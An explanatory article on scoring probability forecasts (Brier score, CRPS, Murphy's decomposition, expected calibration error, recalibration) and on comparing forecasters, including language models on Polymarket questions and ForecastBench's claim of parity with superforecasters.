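When there are more than two outcomes, halving the summed Brier score, as MacKay does, is convenient because the expected loss from a flat answer is then still the chance of being wrong. An honest forecast has an expected loss of ½(1 − Σpᵢ²), where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. A flat answer drawn at random from those probabilities again loses twice as much on average as the honest forecast.

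MacKay imagines a football match between Brazil and Ghana in which one forecaster gives Brazil a 50% chance of winning, a 30% chance of drawing and a 20% chance of losing. If those probabilities are right, forecasting them has an expected loss of 0.31. The expected loss is 0.50 for answering "Brazil will win" and 0.62 for answering with a result drawn at random from the three probabilities. A forecaster who knew nothing about football could give each result a probability of one third, for a loss of 0.33 whatever happened.

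With K outcomes, the break-even accuracy against equal probabilities is (1 + 1/K)/2, which falls from 67% for three outcomes to 62.5% for four and approaches 50% as K grows. On Bahuguna's four-option questions, treating Qwen's majority answers as certain gives an average loss of 0.63, compared with 0.375 for assigning 25% to every option.

For a quantity such as tomorrow's highest temperature, a full forecast gives the probability of staying at or below every possible threshold. The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, calculates the Brier score at each threshold and adds up the results over all of them. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, proves that it is strictly proper. An equivalent formula appears in scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation of a software package:

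CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and E is the expected value. If the forecast is a single number, X and X′ are always equal, so the second term is zero and the score is the absolute error. If the forecast is the true distribution, the outcome behaves like another draw from it, and the expected score is ½ E|X − X′|. A single number drawn at random from the true distribution and used as the forecast has an expected score of E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are still draws from the true distribution. This is again twice the expected score from forecasting the true distribution.

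The best single number is the median, the value the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. How much it worsens the score depends on the shape of the distribution. For a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected absolute distance from the centre is √(2/π) times the standard deviation σ. The difference between two independent draws is also normal, with standard deviation √2 σ. The table follows from these two facts.

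| Forecast of a normal quantity | Expected CRPS | If σ is 3 °C |
|---|---|---|
| The whole distribution | σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ | 1.7 °C |
| The median, as a certainty | √(2/π) σ ≈ 0.80σ | 2.4 °C |
| A random draw, as a certainty | 2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ | 3.4 °C |

The best single number has an expected penalty √2 times that of the honest distribution, or about 41% higher. A rival who knew only the local climate could forecast the usual distribution of temperatures for the time of year. If both distributions are normal, a forecaster who gives single numbers beats this rival only if the forecaster's information removes more than half of the variance.

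### Why certainty can still look good

These losses are averages, and on a single question the flat answer often scores better. If an event with an 80% chance happens, a flat "yes" loses nothing and the honest forecast of 80% loses 0.04, so the flat answer does better 80% of the time. When the event doesn't happen, the flat answer loses 1 and the honest forecast loses 0.64. That difference of 0.36 is large enough to outweigh the more frequent differences of 0.04, so the honest forecast has the lower average loss.

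No alternative forecast could remove this possibility. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) describes a theorem about forecasts that violate the laws of probability, such as 70% for rain and 50% for no rain. For any such forecast, there is another that gets a lower penalty under a proper rule whatever happens. This is not true of a forecast that satisfies the laws. Since "100% for rain, 0% for no rain" satisfies them, the case against it depends entirely on how often it will be wrong.

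Suppose there are n independent questions, each with the same chance p that "yes" is right, and that k of the flat answers turn out wrong. Their total loss is k, while the honest forecasts lose (n − k)(1 − p)² + kp². Comparing the two shows that the flat answers are ahead only if

k < n(1 − p)/2

The expected number of errors is n(1 − p), so flat answers score better only when they contain fewer than half that many. For p = 80%, the chances of this are as follows.

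| Questions | Flat answers win if errors number | Chance that flat answers win | Chance of a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80% | none |
| 5 | 0 | 33% | none |
| 10 | 0 | 11% | 27% |
| 20 | 0 or 1 | 7% | 14% |
| 100 | 9 or fewer | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The chance that flat answers beat honest ones does not fall smoothly as questions are added, because errors come in whole numbers. With ten questions a single error produces a tie, but with eleven, flat answers still win after one error, so their chance of winning rises to 32%. It also takes more questions to show that flat answers are worse when each is more likely to be right. If every "yes" has a 95% chance of being right, flat answers still beat honest ones 36% of the time over twenty questions and 12% of the time over a hundred, although the average difference in score per question is smaller.

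Contestants in MacKay's football tournaments exploited this luck. Players who were behind with a few matches left could gamble by predicting definite results instead of giving their real probabilities. After the organizers switched from the Brier score to the log score, some players did this near the end and finished with a score of minus infinity.

### When one answer is the right thing to give

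Many people who ask for a prediction need a single answer. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) lists decision making, reporting requirements and tradition among the reasons. Statisticians call a single-valued prediction of a quantity a *point forecast*. Giving one is reasonable if the forecaster and the person asking both know how it will be used.

The simplest case is a choice between two actions. The farmer with the exposed hay should cover it whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. An adviser who knows this threshold can just say "cover it", and the farmer doesn't need to know whether the chance was 30% or 80%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes scoring rules that match such decisions, each of which checks only whether the forecast lies above or below one threshold. Accuracy is the special case with a threshold of 50%. At a 30% chance of rain,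 "no rain" is therefore the most accurate answer, even though this farmer should cover the hay. If the adviser doesn't know the threshold, or has several listeners with different thresholds, a probability is more useful.

In the other case, the customer has fixed the loss function in advance. Suppose a repair will take one day with probability 40%, two days with probability 25% and ten days with probability 35%. The best single answer depends on how the customer measures the error.

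| Answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Chance of being exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 days (the mean) | 17.0 | 3.9 | 0% |
| 2 days (the median) | 22.8 | 3.2 | 25% |
| 1 day (the likeliest) | 28.6 | 3.4 | 40% |

The mean is the best answer for squared error, because the expected squared error of any answer equals the variance plus the squared distance between the answer and the mean. The median is best for absolute error. Raising an answer slightly moves it closer to every outcome above it and further from every outcome below it, and these changes balance on average when half the probability lies on each side. For accuracy, the best answer is the most likely outcome. Continuous quantities need a tolerance, because the chance of being exactly right is zero. If an answer counts as correct when it is within some limit of the outcome, the best answer is the midpoint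 of the most likely interval whose width is twice that limit.

Gneiting shows what can go wrong if nobody specifies the scoring function. He simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. A "statistician" knew how the simulation worked and gave the correct mean for each day, an "optimist" always said 5, and a "pessimist" always said 0.05. The statistician won easily on squared error. But the pessimist beat the statistician on absolute error, by 0.96 to 0.97, and when Gneiting divided each error by the forecast, the optimist beat the statistician by 0.87 to 0.97. A fourth forecaster, who had the statistician's knowledge and also knew which scoring function would apply, beat everyone on those two scores with 0.86 and 0.75. Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a point forecast must either disclose the scoring function beforehand or ask for a particular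 feature of the distribution, such as the mean, and then score the answers with a function that suits that feature.

The same principle applies to language models that answer with numbers. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) proposes drawing several answers from a model and using them to calculate the best single number for the chosen loss. For squared error, that number is their average. According to *RELISH* (2026), this method did better than both choosing the most likely words and taking a majority vote at rating how similar two texts are in meaning and at judging sentiment. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tested a similar idea on models that grade other models' answers. The average of all the possible grades, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them, was more accurate than the most probable grade in 92 of 120 comparisons.

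## Separating miscalibration from lack of knowledge

Someone who claims certainty every time and is right 75% of the time has a Brier score of 0.25, the same as someone who knows nothing and always says 50%. The ignorant forecaster has to learn more to improve, but the overconfident one can lower the score to about 0.19 just by saying 75% instead of 100%.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula in 1973 that separates these faults. Sort the forecasts into groups, one for each probability the forecaster used. Suppose that group k contains nₖ of the N forecasts, that pₖ is their stated probability, and that a fraction fₖ of them came true. If f is the fraction that came true overall, the average Brier score equals

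Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f)

Meteorologists call these terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The reliability term measures miscalibration, so despite its name a high value is bad. Resolution measures how far the event's frequency in each group differs from its overall frequency, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens and not, as the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert stress, on the quality of the forecasts.

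Suppose someone answers 20 quiz questions and states a confidence with each answer. The last two columns give each group's contribution to reliability and resolution.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Frequency | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 90% | 0 | 0.0200 |
| All | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.0125 | 0.0450 |

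The uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the Brier score is 0.0125 − 0.045 + 0.21 = 0.1775.

If the player had given the same answers flatly, all 20 would form a single group at 100%, of which 70% were right. Reliability would be (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and resolution zero, for a score of 0.09 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.30. For any accuracy a, the same sum is

(1 − a)² + a(1 − a) = 1 − a

This equals the error rate, as expected for flat answers. If a forecaster's Brier score and error rate match on test after test, the forecaster is almost certainly reporting 100% every time. A single match could be a coincidence, since a forecaster who says 50% every time and is right 75% of the time also has a Brier score and an error rate of 0.25.

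Zero resolution here means that the confidences don't separate right answers from wrong ones. The answers can still contain knowledge. The yes-or-no rain forecaster from the first section was right on 83 days of 100. Scoring those answers as claims to be correct gives 0.029 − 0 + 0.141 = 0.170. Scoring them as forecasts of rain puts them into two groups, "yes" and "no", and gives 0.029 − 0.087 + 0.228 = 0.170. The total is the same, but the flat answers now have considerable resolution, because it rained much more often on "yes" days than on "no" days.

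### Other scoring rules

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* replaces Murphy's long derivation with a comparison of three scores. The quiz player scored 0.1775. Replacing each stated confidence with its group's frequency would have given 0.165, and saying 70%, the base rate, every time would have given 0.21. Reliability is the improvement from using the group frequencies instead of the stated confidences, 0.1775 − 0.165. Resolution is the improvement from using the group frequencies instead of the base rate, 0.21 − 0.165. Uncertainty is the base rate's score, 0.21.

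Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score for a finite number of outcomes splits in the same way, with no negative terms, so this comparison does not require squared differences. The quiz player's log score is 0.032 − 0.112 + 0.611 = 0.531. For the flat answers, the reliability term is infinite.

Bröcker also connected resolution with information. Anyone who has the graded rain forecasts can reproduce the yes-or-no ones by turning 10% and 30% into "no" and 80% into "yes". If one set of forecasts can be converted into another in this way, with or without added randomness, the first set has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper rule. If neither set can be converted into the other, different rules may rank them differently. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, give an example with two perfectly calibrated forecasters of ten events. The first says 20% five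 times and 80% five times. The second says 50% six times, 0% twice and 100% twice. The second does better under the Brier score (0.15 against 0.16, where lower is better), while the first does very slightly better under the spherical score.

### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of an event against its stated probability, with one point for each group of forecasts. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. When forecasters use many different probabilities, each group has to cover a range of them, and NOAA's *Probability Verification* uses intervals of ten percentage points. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* pools 16 years of forecasts for North America in its example.

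A point below the diagonal means overconfidence when the forecast is a confidence in an answer. When the forecast is the probability of an event such as rain, overconfidence makes the curve flatter than the diagonal, because events considered unlikely happen more often than forecast and events considered likely happen less often. Training material from UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, includes such a curve for an ensemble of weather forecasts. The event happened 3% of the time when no member of the ensemble predicted it and about 86% of the time when every member did.

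The diagram also shows resolution if you add a horizontal line at the base rate. Reliability is the average squared vertical distance of the forecasts from the diagonal, and resolution is their average squared distance from the horizontal line. *RelDiag*, a program from the German climate computing centre (DKRZ), can also draw a "no-skill" line halfway between the two. Groups closer to the diagonal than to the base-rate line improve the Brier score, and groups closer to the base-rate line worsen it. The quiz player's 80% answers are 20 points from the diagonal and only 10 from the base rate, so saying 70% would have been better for those five questions.

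Readers also need to know how many forecasts each point represents. If five answers each have a 60% chance of being right, the standard deviation of the observed frequency is 22 percentage points, so the quiz player's gaps of 10 and 20 percentage points could easily be luck.

### Expected calibration error and the signed gap

Researchers who study language models usually summarize the diagram in one number, the *expected calibration error* or ECE. It averages the absolute distances from the diagonal instead of the squared ones:

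ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |pₖ − fₖ|

Here pₖ is the average confidence in group k, since a group may now cover a range of confidences. The quiz player's ECE is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075. Ten equal ranges are a common choice. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds an eleventh group for confidences of exactly 100%, which separates claims of certainty from claims of 92%.

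The *signed calibration gap* is the average confidence minus the accuracy. For the quiz player it is 72.5% − 70%, or 2.5 points of overconfidence. The gap is smaller than the ECE because underconfidence at 30% cancels half of the overconfidence at 80%. The ECE counts both errors but doesn't show their direction, so the two numbers are more useful together. For someone who always claims certainty, both numbers equal the error rate.

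Neither number measures resolution. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifier calibration, points out that a program can achieve an ECE of zero by ignoring its input and giving every case the same base-rate probabilities. When accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence also gives a deceptively low ECE, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns. For example, a model that gives every answer 100% confidence and is right 97% of the time has an ECE of only 0.03, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

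The ECE also depends on how the evaluator groups the answers. With all 20 quiz answers in one group, it falls from 0.075 to 0.025, because errors in opposite directions cancel before the formula takes absolute values. Splitting a group never lowers the ECE, and smaller groups have larger chance errors, which push it up. The grouping matters more for language models because they state their confidence using only a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on a set of exam questions differed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 groups, because most of the model's confidences were close to 90%, 95% or 100%.

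The number of groups sometimes decides which model looks better. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of an image classifier and found that the relationship between calibration error and predictive quality reversed when the number of groups rose from 5 to 2,000. In other cases the ranking is stable. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) ranked methods of correcting the confidence of programs that label the parts of an image, and the ranking was stable from 20 groups to 50.

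Giving every distinct probability its own group avoids having to choose the groups, but it makes the ECE very sensitive to tiny changes in the forecasts. Suppose an event always happens in half of the cases and never happens in the other half. If a forecaster says 50% for all of them, the ECE is zero. If the forecaster instead says 50.1% for one half and 49.9% for the other, the ECE jumps to about 0.5. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) uses a similar pair of forecasts to show that ECE is discontinuous. A smoothed version replaces the groups with a curve fitted to the data, but according to *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) it keeps ECE's other main drawbacks.

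### How to cheat a calibration measure

ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can often get a lower ECE by misreporting them. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. If forecasts are grouped by their exact value, almost every honest forecast is alone in its group, where the observed frequency can only be 0 or 1. The honest forecaster's expected ECE is then about 0.48, while someone who says 50% for 1,000 such events has an expected ECE of about 0.013.

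Using ten equal ranges reduces the honest forecaster's expected ECE to about 0.025, which is still roughly twice as high. Even a miscalibrated forecaster who said 51% every time would have a lower expected ECE. Hartline and colleagues proved more generally that, for ECE and the other measures known at the time, replacing all the forecasts with their average never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes.

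A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast has other ways to lower their ECE dishonestly. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes events that come in threes: a fair coin toss, an impossible event and a certain one. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Their ECE will usually be above zero, because the tosses usually won't come up heads exactly half the time. A dishonest forecaster can offset each toss by saying 50% for the impossible event after heads, or for the certain event after tails. Exactly half of the events given 50% then happen, so the ECE is zero. But the Brier score gets worse, doubling from 0.083 to 0.167.

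Proper scores reward honesty, but they don't measure calibration alone. A forecaster who correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads on every toss will always have a Brier score of 0.25, whereas a calibration measure should approach zero. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore looked for a calibration measure that also rewards honesty. They proposed computing a smoothed calibration error on random subsets of the forecasts and averaging the results. A dishonest forecaster can't know which forecasts will be in the same subset, and so gains little by misreporting to cancel earlier errors. Under this measure, honest forecasts have an expected error within a constant factor of the lowest achievable.

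Hartline and colleagues removed the constant factor for forecasts that are all made before any outcome is known. Their measure cuts the scale from 0 to 1 at a random point and adds up the forecasts minus the outcomes on each side. It then squares the two sums, adds them and divides by the square of the number of forecasts, T. The final figure is the average over all possible cuts. In expectation it equals

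(the same measure with true probabilities in place of outcomes) + (1/T²) Σ pₜ(1 − pₜ)

where pₜ is the true probability of event t. Honest forecasts reduce the left-hand term to zero, and no forecast can change the other. The usual squared calibration error lacks this property because it divides each group's squared sum by the size of the group. Chance then adds roughly the same amount for every group, so forecasters gain by using fewer groups. Without that division, the contribution of chance is the same for any grouping.

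When forecasters report confidence in an answer they chose themselves, they can sometimes lower the measured error by choosing one that is less likely to be right but easier to assess. Lu and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty for wrong answers, equal to the error rate divided by the number of questions. In their image experiments, the honest measures kept the same overall trend with 5 groups and with 2,000.

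*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proved that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure can both always reward honesty and reliably distinguish calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts on long records. For example, ten coin tosses might be followed by ten events that are certain to happen. If all the tosses come up tails, an honest forecaster's record contains ten forecasts of 50% for heads, none of which came true. Saying 50% for the ten certain events too would make the record look perfect. But ten tails in a row has only a 1 in 1,024 chance, and the paper also constructs measures under which the possible gain from dishonesty shrinks almost exponentially as the record grows. These measures ignore errors small enough to be chance and add a small multiple of the Brier score.

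### A lower Brier score does not mean better calibration

The Brier score depends on resolution as well as calibration, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean better-calibrated forecasts, though people often assume it does. In the rain example, the overconfident yes-or-no forecaster scored better than the perfectly calibrated base-rate forecaster because greater resolution more than made up for the miscalibration.

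The same thing happens with language models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three sources of confidence on 842 answers from small models. Agreement among repeated answers had the best Brier score, 0.147, but the worst reliability term, 0.008. The models' stated confidence, after correction, had the worst Brier score, 0.171, but the best reliability term, 0.002, largely because it stayed close to the base rate.

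Their figures for stated confidence also contain a small discrepancy, since reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty comes to 0.172, not 0.171. Siegert explains that Murphy's terms need not add up exactly when a group contains different probabilities, because the formula then describes the group averages instead of the original forecasts. Calculating the terms as differences between scores removes the discrepancy.

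A lower Brier score proves better calibration if the resolution and the questions are unchanged. Both stay the same when someone changes the probability assigned to each group of forecasts but keeps every forecast in its original group.

### Recalibration

Changing the numbers in this way is called recalibration. It uses past forecasts with known outcomes to estimate how often events happened at each stated probability, then adjusts new forecasts to match. If events that a forecaster gave an 80% chance have happened 60% of the time, the forecaster's next 80% becomes 60%. The simplest method groups past forecasts by stated probability and uses the observed frequency in each group. Siegert also mentions logistic regression, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve and is less likely to pick up chance variation in the data.

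Recalibration can correct any consistent error in the forecast probabilities, even that of Savage's perfect fool. Zhu and Ebert note that it cannot improve resolution. By Bröcker's theorem, the best expected score obtainable from the original forecasts alone comes from replacing each forecast with the true frequency of the outcome when that forecast is given.

For the yes-or-no rain forecaster, the map turns "no" into 16% and "yes" into 80%. This lowers the Brier score from 0.170 to 0.141, compared with 0.135 for the graded forecaster. The remaining gap of 0.006 exists because the yes-or-no forecaster merged the 10% days with the 30% days, and no map can separate them again. A farmer who is told 16% would still leave the hay uncovered on all of those days. Likewise, someone who is certain of every answer and right 70% of the time can improve their Brier score from 0.30 to 0.21 by saying 70%,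 but listeners still won't know which answers to check.

Recalibration improves some forecasts very little. Siegert studied forecasts of average European summer temperatures for 27 years, after removing a constant warm bias. Recalibration improved their CRPS only from 0.138 to 0.136 degrees. The historical distribution of temperatures scored 0.22, so most of the forecasts' advantage over it came from resolution. But summers had been getting warmer, and a simple forecast based on the previous summer scored 0.18. With that forecast as the reference, the resolution term fell from 0.079 to 0.043. A base rate that ignores an obvious trend can therefore make forecasters look more knowledgeable than they are.

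Estimates of the benefit of recalibration are too high if they come from the same data used to fit the recalibration map. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* describes this bias in Murphy's decomposition. In the extreme case, every forecast is a different number, so each group has only one outcome and its frequency is 0 or 1. The recalibrated forecasts then have a perfect score on the old data even if the forecaster was guessing. Testing the map on new outcomes avoids this bias, but the map may still fail later if the forecaster's habits change or the new questions are of a different kind.

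In the simplest form of a method that Foster and Hart call *calibeating*, you wait for the original forecaster to give a probability, then announce how often the event has happened on earlier occasions when they gave the same one. If they use a limited set of numbers, your long-run Brier score will be no higher than theirs minus their reliability term, which removes the penalty for their miscalibration while keeping the benefit of their resolution. This holds whatever the outcomes are, so the future doesn't have to resemble the past.

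Foster and Hart (2026) examined whether the guarantee holds for other proper scores. It doesn't automatically, because proper rules can disagree about resolution, as their example of two forecasters of ten events showed. They proved that the running averages work for every proper rule whose penalties change smoothly enough with the forecast. For all bounded proper rules, they gave a more elaborate method that also produces calibrated forecasts. It partly randomizes its forecasts and keeps separate records for each combination of the original forecast and its own forecast. These results don't cover the log score, because its penalties have no upper limit.

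## Comparing forecasters on real events

Nobody knows the true probability of a real event, so a forecaster's average score means little without something to compare it with. Much of the score depends on the questions. Always forecasting the base rate gives a Brier score of 0.25 in a town where it rains on half of all days, and 0.09 in a town where it rains one day in ten. Dividing scores by the local base-rate score doesn't make them comparable, because it also rescales the differences due to skill. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments about different events.

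A fair comparison therefore needs two forecasters who answer the same questions at about the same time. For each question, subtract one score from the other. If the first forecaster says q and the second says r, the difference between their Brier scores is

(q − r)(q + r − 2x)

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the forecasts are 80% and 60%. If the event happens, the first forecaster does better by 0.12, and if it doesn't, worse by 0.28. These two values are 0.40 apart, twice the gap between the forecasts. The standard deviation of the difference is therefore at most the gap itself, 0.20, which it reaches when the event has a 50% chance.

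### How many questions it takes

MacKay derives a rule of thumb from this limit. If two forecasters typically differ by 10 percentage points, the average difference between their scores over 100 questions has a standard error of at most 0.1/√100, or 0.01. A lead of 0.02 is then at least two standard errors, so luck is an unlikely explanation. MacKay won his department's 2010 World Cup tournament by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes that he probably got lucky.

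His limit treats the questions as fixed, but their selection is also partly luck. A *bootstrap* accounts for chance in both the outcomes and the selection of questions. The evaluator draws a new set of questions at random from the old one, allowing repeats, recalculates the average difference, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form an interval for the true difference. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gives such intervals for five pairs of language models on between 1,152 and 1,502 questions. The widths of these intervals imply that the paired difference had a standard deviation of between 0.13 and 0.21 per question.

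If s is that standard deviation, you need (2.8s/0.02)² questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.02. With (1.96s/0.02)² questions, the 95% interval excludes zero only if the observed gap is at least 0.02, which happens about half the time when the true gap is 0.02.

| Standard deviation per question | An observed gap of 0.02 excludes zero | 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.02 |
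|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 96 questions | 196 questions |
| 0.15 | 216 | 441 |
| 0.20 | 384 | 784 |

Distinguishing two forecasters whose scores differ by 0.02 takes several hundred questions if both answer the same ones, and far more if they don't. For two of the Claude models in Li and colleagues' study, it would take about 430 shared questions, or about 1,500 per model if they answered separate sets. Using the same questions helps this much because forecasters tend to do badly on the same ones.

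All these figures assume independent outcomes. Ten questions about one election provide much less evidence than ten about unrelated events. A forecaster who skips the hard questions will also look better than one who answers everything. Li and colleagues compared each pair of models only on the questions that both answered.

### A test on 3,000 Polymarket questions

A paired comparison shows which forecaster is better, but both could still be poor, so Li and colleagues also compared each model with the base rate. They drew 3,000 yes-or-no questions from more than 600,000 resolved markets on Polymarket, a prediction market, covering nine fields from crypto to weather. Four Claude models and two Qwen models received only the text of each question, without news or market prices, and replied with a probability.

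About half of the questions had resolved by the end of 2024, and the rest resolved after June 2025. A constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of "yes" scored 0.216 on the later questions.

| Model | Brier score | Improvement on the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
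| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.018 |

The Claude models clearly beat the base rate. The larger Qwen model did not differ significantly from it, and the smaller one was significantly worse. Newer Claude versions were no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1, by 0.009 (interval 0.001 to 0.017).

Li and colleagues list January 2026 as the end of Sonnet 4.6's training data, and about 480 of its 1,152 later questions had resolved by then. They nevertheless describe the later questions as beyond the training data of all four Claude models. Sonnet 4.6 still did no better than Sonnet 4.5, so any answers in its training data gave it no visible advantage.

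The results describe models from 2024 and 2025 working from memory. Current systems search the news before forecasting, and the market price is a better reference for them because it reflects what traders know. Li and colleagues did not compare forecasts with market prices. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms found that crowd forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, with systematic bias in some important areas.

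### How ForecastBench works

The best-known comparison of language models with people is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It compares the models with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier geopolitical tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the design as of October 2025. Every two weeks the institute issues 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from public data (for example, whether a measure of expected inflation will have risen in a year's time). The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets (for example, whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030). The overall score gives both halves equal weight.

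The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and newer models have answered different ones, so the institute adjusts each score for difficulty. For dataset questions, it fits a statistical model in which every score is the sum of one number for the forecaster and another for the question. Two forecasters who never shared a question can then be compared through others who answered some of each one's questions. For market questions, difficulty is the squared error of the market price. A forecaster with a squared error of 0.30 on a question where the market's was 0.35 gets credit for a good forecast.

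In March 2026 the institute began reporting results on a scale from 0 to 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the *Brier Index* as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

| Record | Brier score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Certain and right every time | 0 | 100 |
| Certain every time, wrong once in 100 | 0.01 | 90 |
| Certain every time, wrong 10 times in 100 | 0.10 | 68 |
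| Always 50% | 0.25 | 50 |
| Certain and wrong every time | 1 | 0 |

A single forecast that is certain and wrong scores 0. In a long record, the square root makes the first few errors lower the score sharply. One wrong answer given with certainty, among 100 otherwise perfect answers, lowers it by ten points.

The index also isn't a proper scoring rule, as Kučinskas and colleagues acknowledged after readers corrected them. On a single question, the square root of the squared error is just the absolute error, so a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance gets the best expected index by announcing 100%. With ten independent questions that each have a 70% chance, the best announcement is about 72%, and with the hundreds of questions in ForecastBench, the incentive to exaggerate is negligible. The institute averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so the index and the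 Brier score rank forecasters in the same order.

### The claim of parity

In October 2025, the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that models would catch up in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the gap was 0.017 by January 2026. These estimates depend partly on the scale. When Kučinskas and colleagues fitted the line to index values instead of Brier scores, the estimated date moved from March to May 2027.

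The announcement came sooner, in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models with news searches. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters overall gave a p-value of 0.41, which is almost no evidence that it was worse. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

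A high p-value is only weak evidence that two forecasters are equally good, since a real difference can go undetected in a small sample. By August 2026, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. With a standard deviation of 0.15 per question, even a paired comparison on 57 questions would have a standard error of 0.02, as large as the gap in October 2025. The institute warned that the intervals overlapped substantially and that its extrapolation from 2024 was becoming less reliable.

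Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputed the claim within days. Its *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human standard comes from a single exercise in July 2024, in which people worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams, which the company says do better than individuals. An earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, says that AI developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters could not do.

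The company also considers the answers to many market questions too easy to look up. One question asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is more like a dataset question than the unfamiliar political risks its clients ask about. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its points about the baseline are sound, and the institute concedes the main one.

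A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out that it compared a single model with the median forecast of a crowd. This also favours the humans, because a crowd's median is usually more accurate than its members' individual forecasts. Cassi's system partly meets this objection by combining several models.

### Systems that repeat the market price

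Good Judgment's remaining objection is that entrants can copy market prices. On the main leaderboard, entrants receive the market price from about ten days before their forecasts are due, and copying a good price produces a good score without any forecasting ability. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

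*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis from August, calculated that submitting the price in the prompt unchanged would have produced a Brier Index of 70.9 on market questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. The institute also runs its own basic models on identical questions with and without the price. Their median index was 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, still below the score for copying the price exactly.

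Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market. After correcting for the number of tests, it found 442 significantly worse and none significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters were significantly better than the market, by 0.022 and 0.017 Brier points respectively. Chance alone could produce about two such results in 527 tests, but other people had singled out these two entries before Dominus ran the tests, so they deserve more weight than if they had been picked out afterwards.

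Dominus describes 442 entries as losing to the price in their prompts, but the test uses the market price on the day forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer and had a better Brier score (0.077 against 0.084), so an entry that copied the older price exactly would tend to fail the test. On the published leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries, still three quarters, did no better than copying the price they were given. A forecast close to the price also doesn't prove copying, since a good independent forecaster would often agree with the market.

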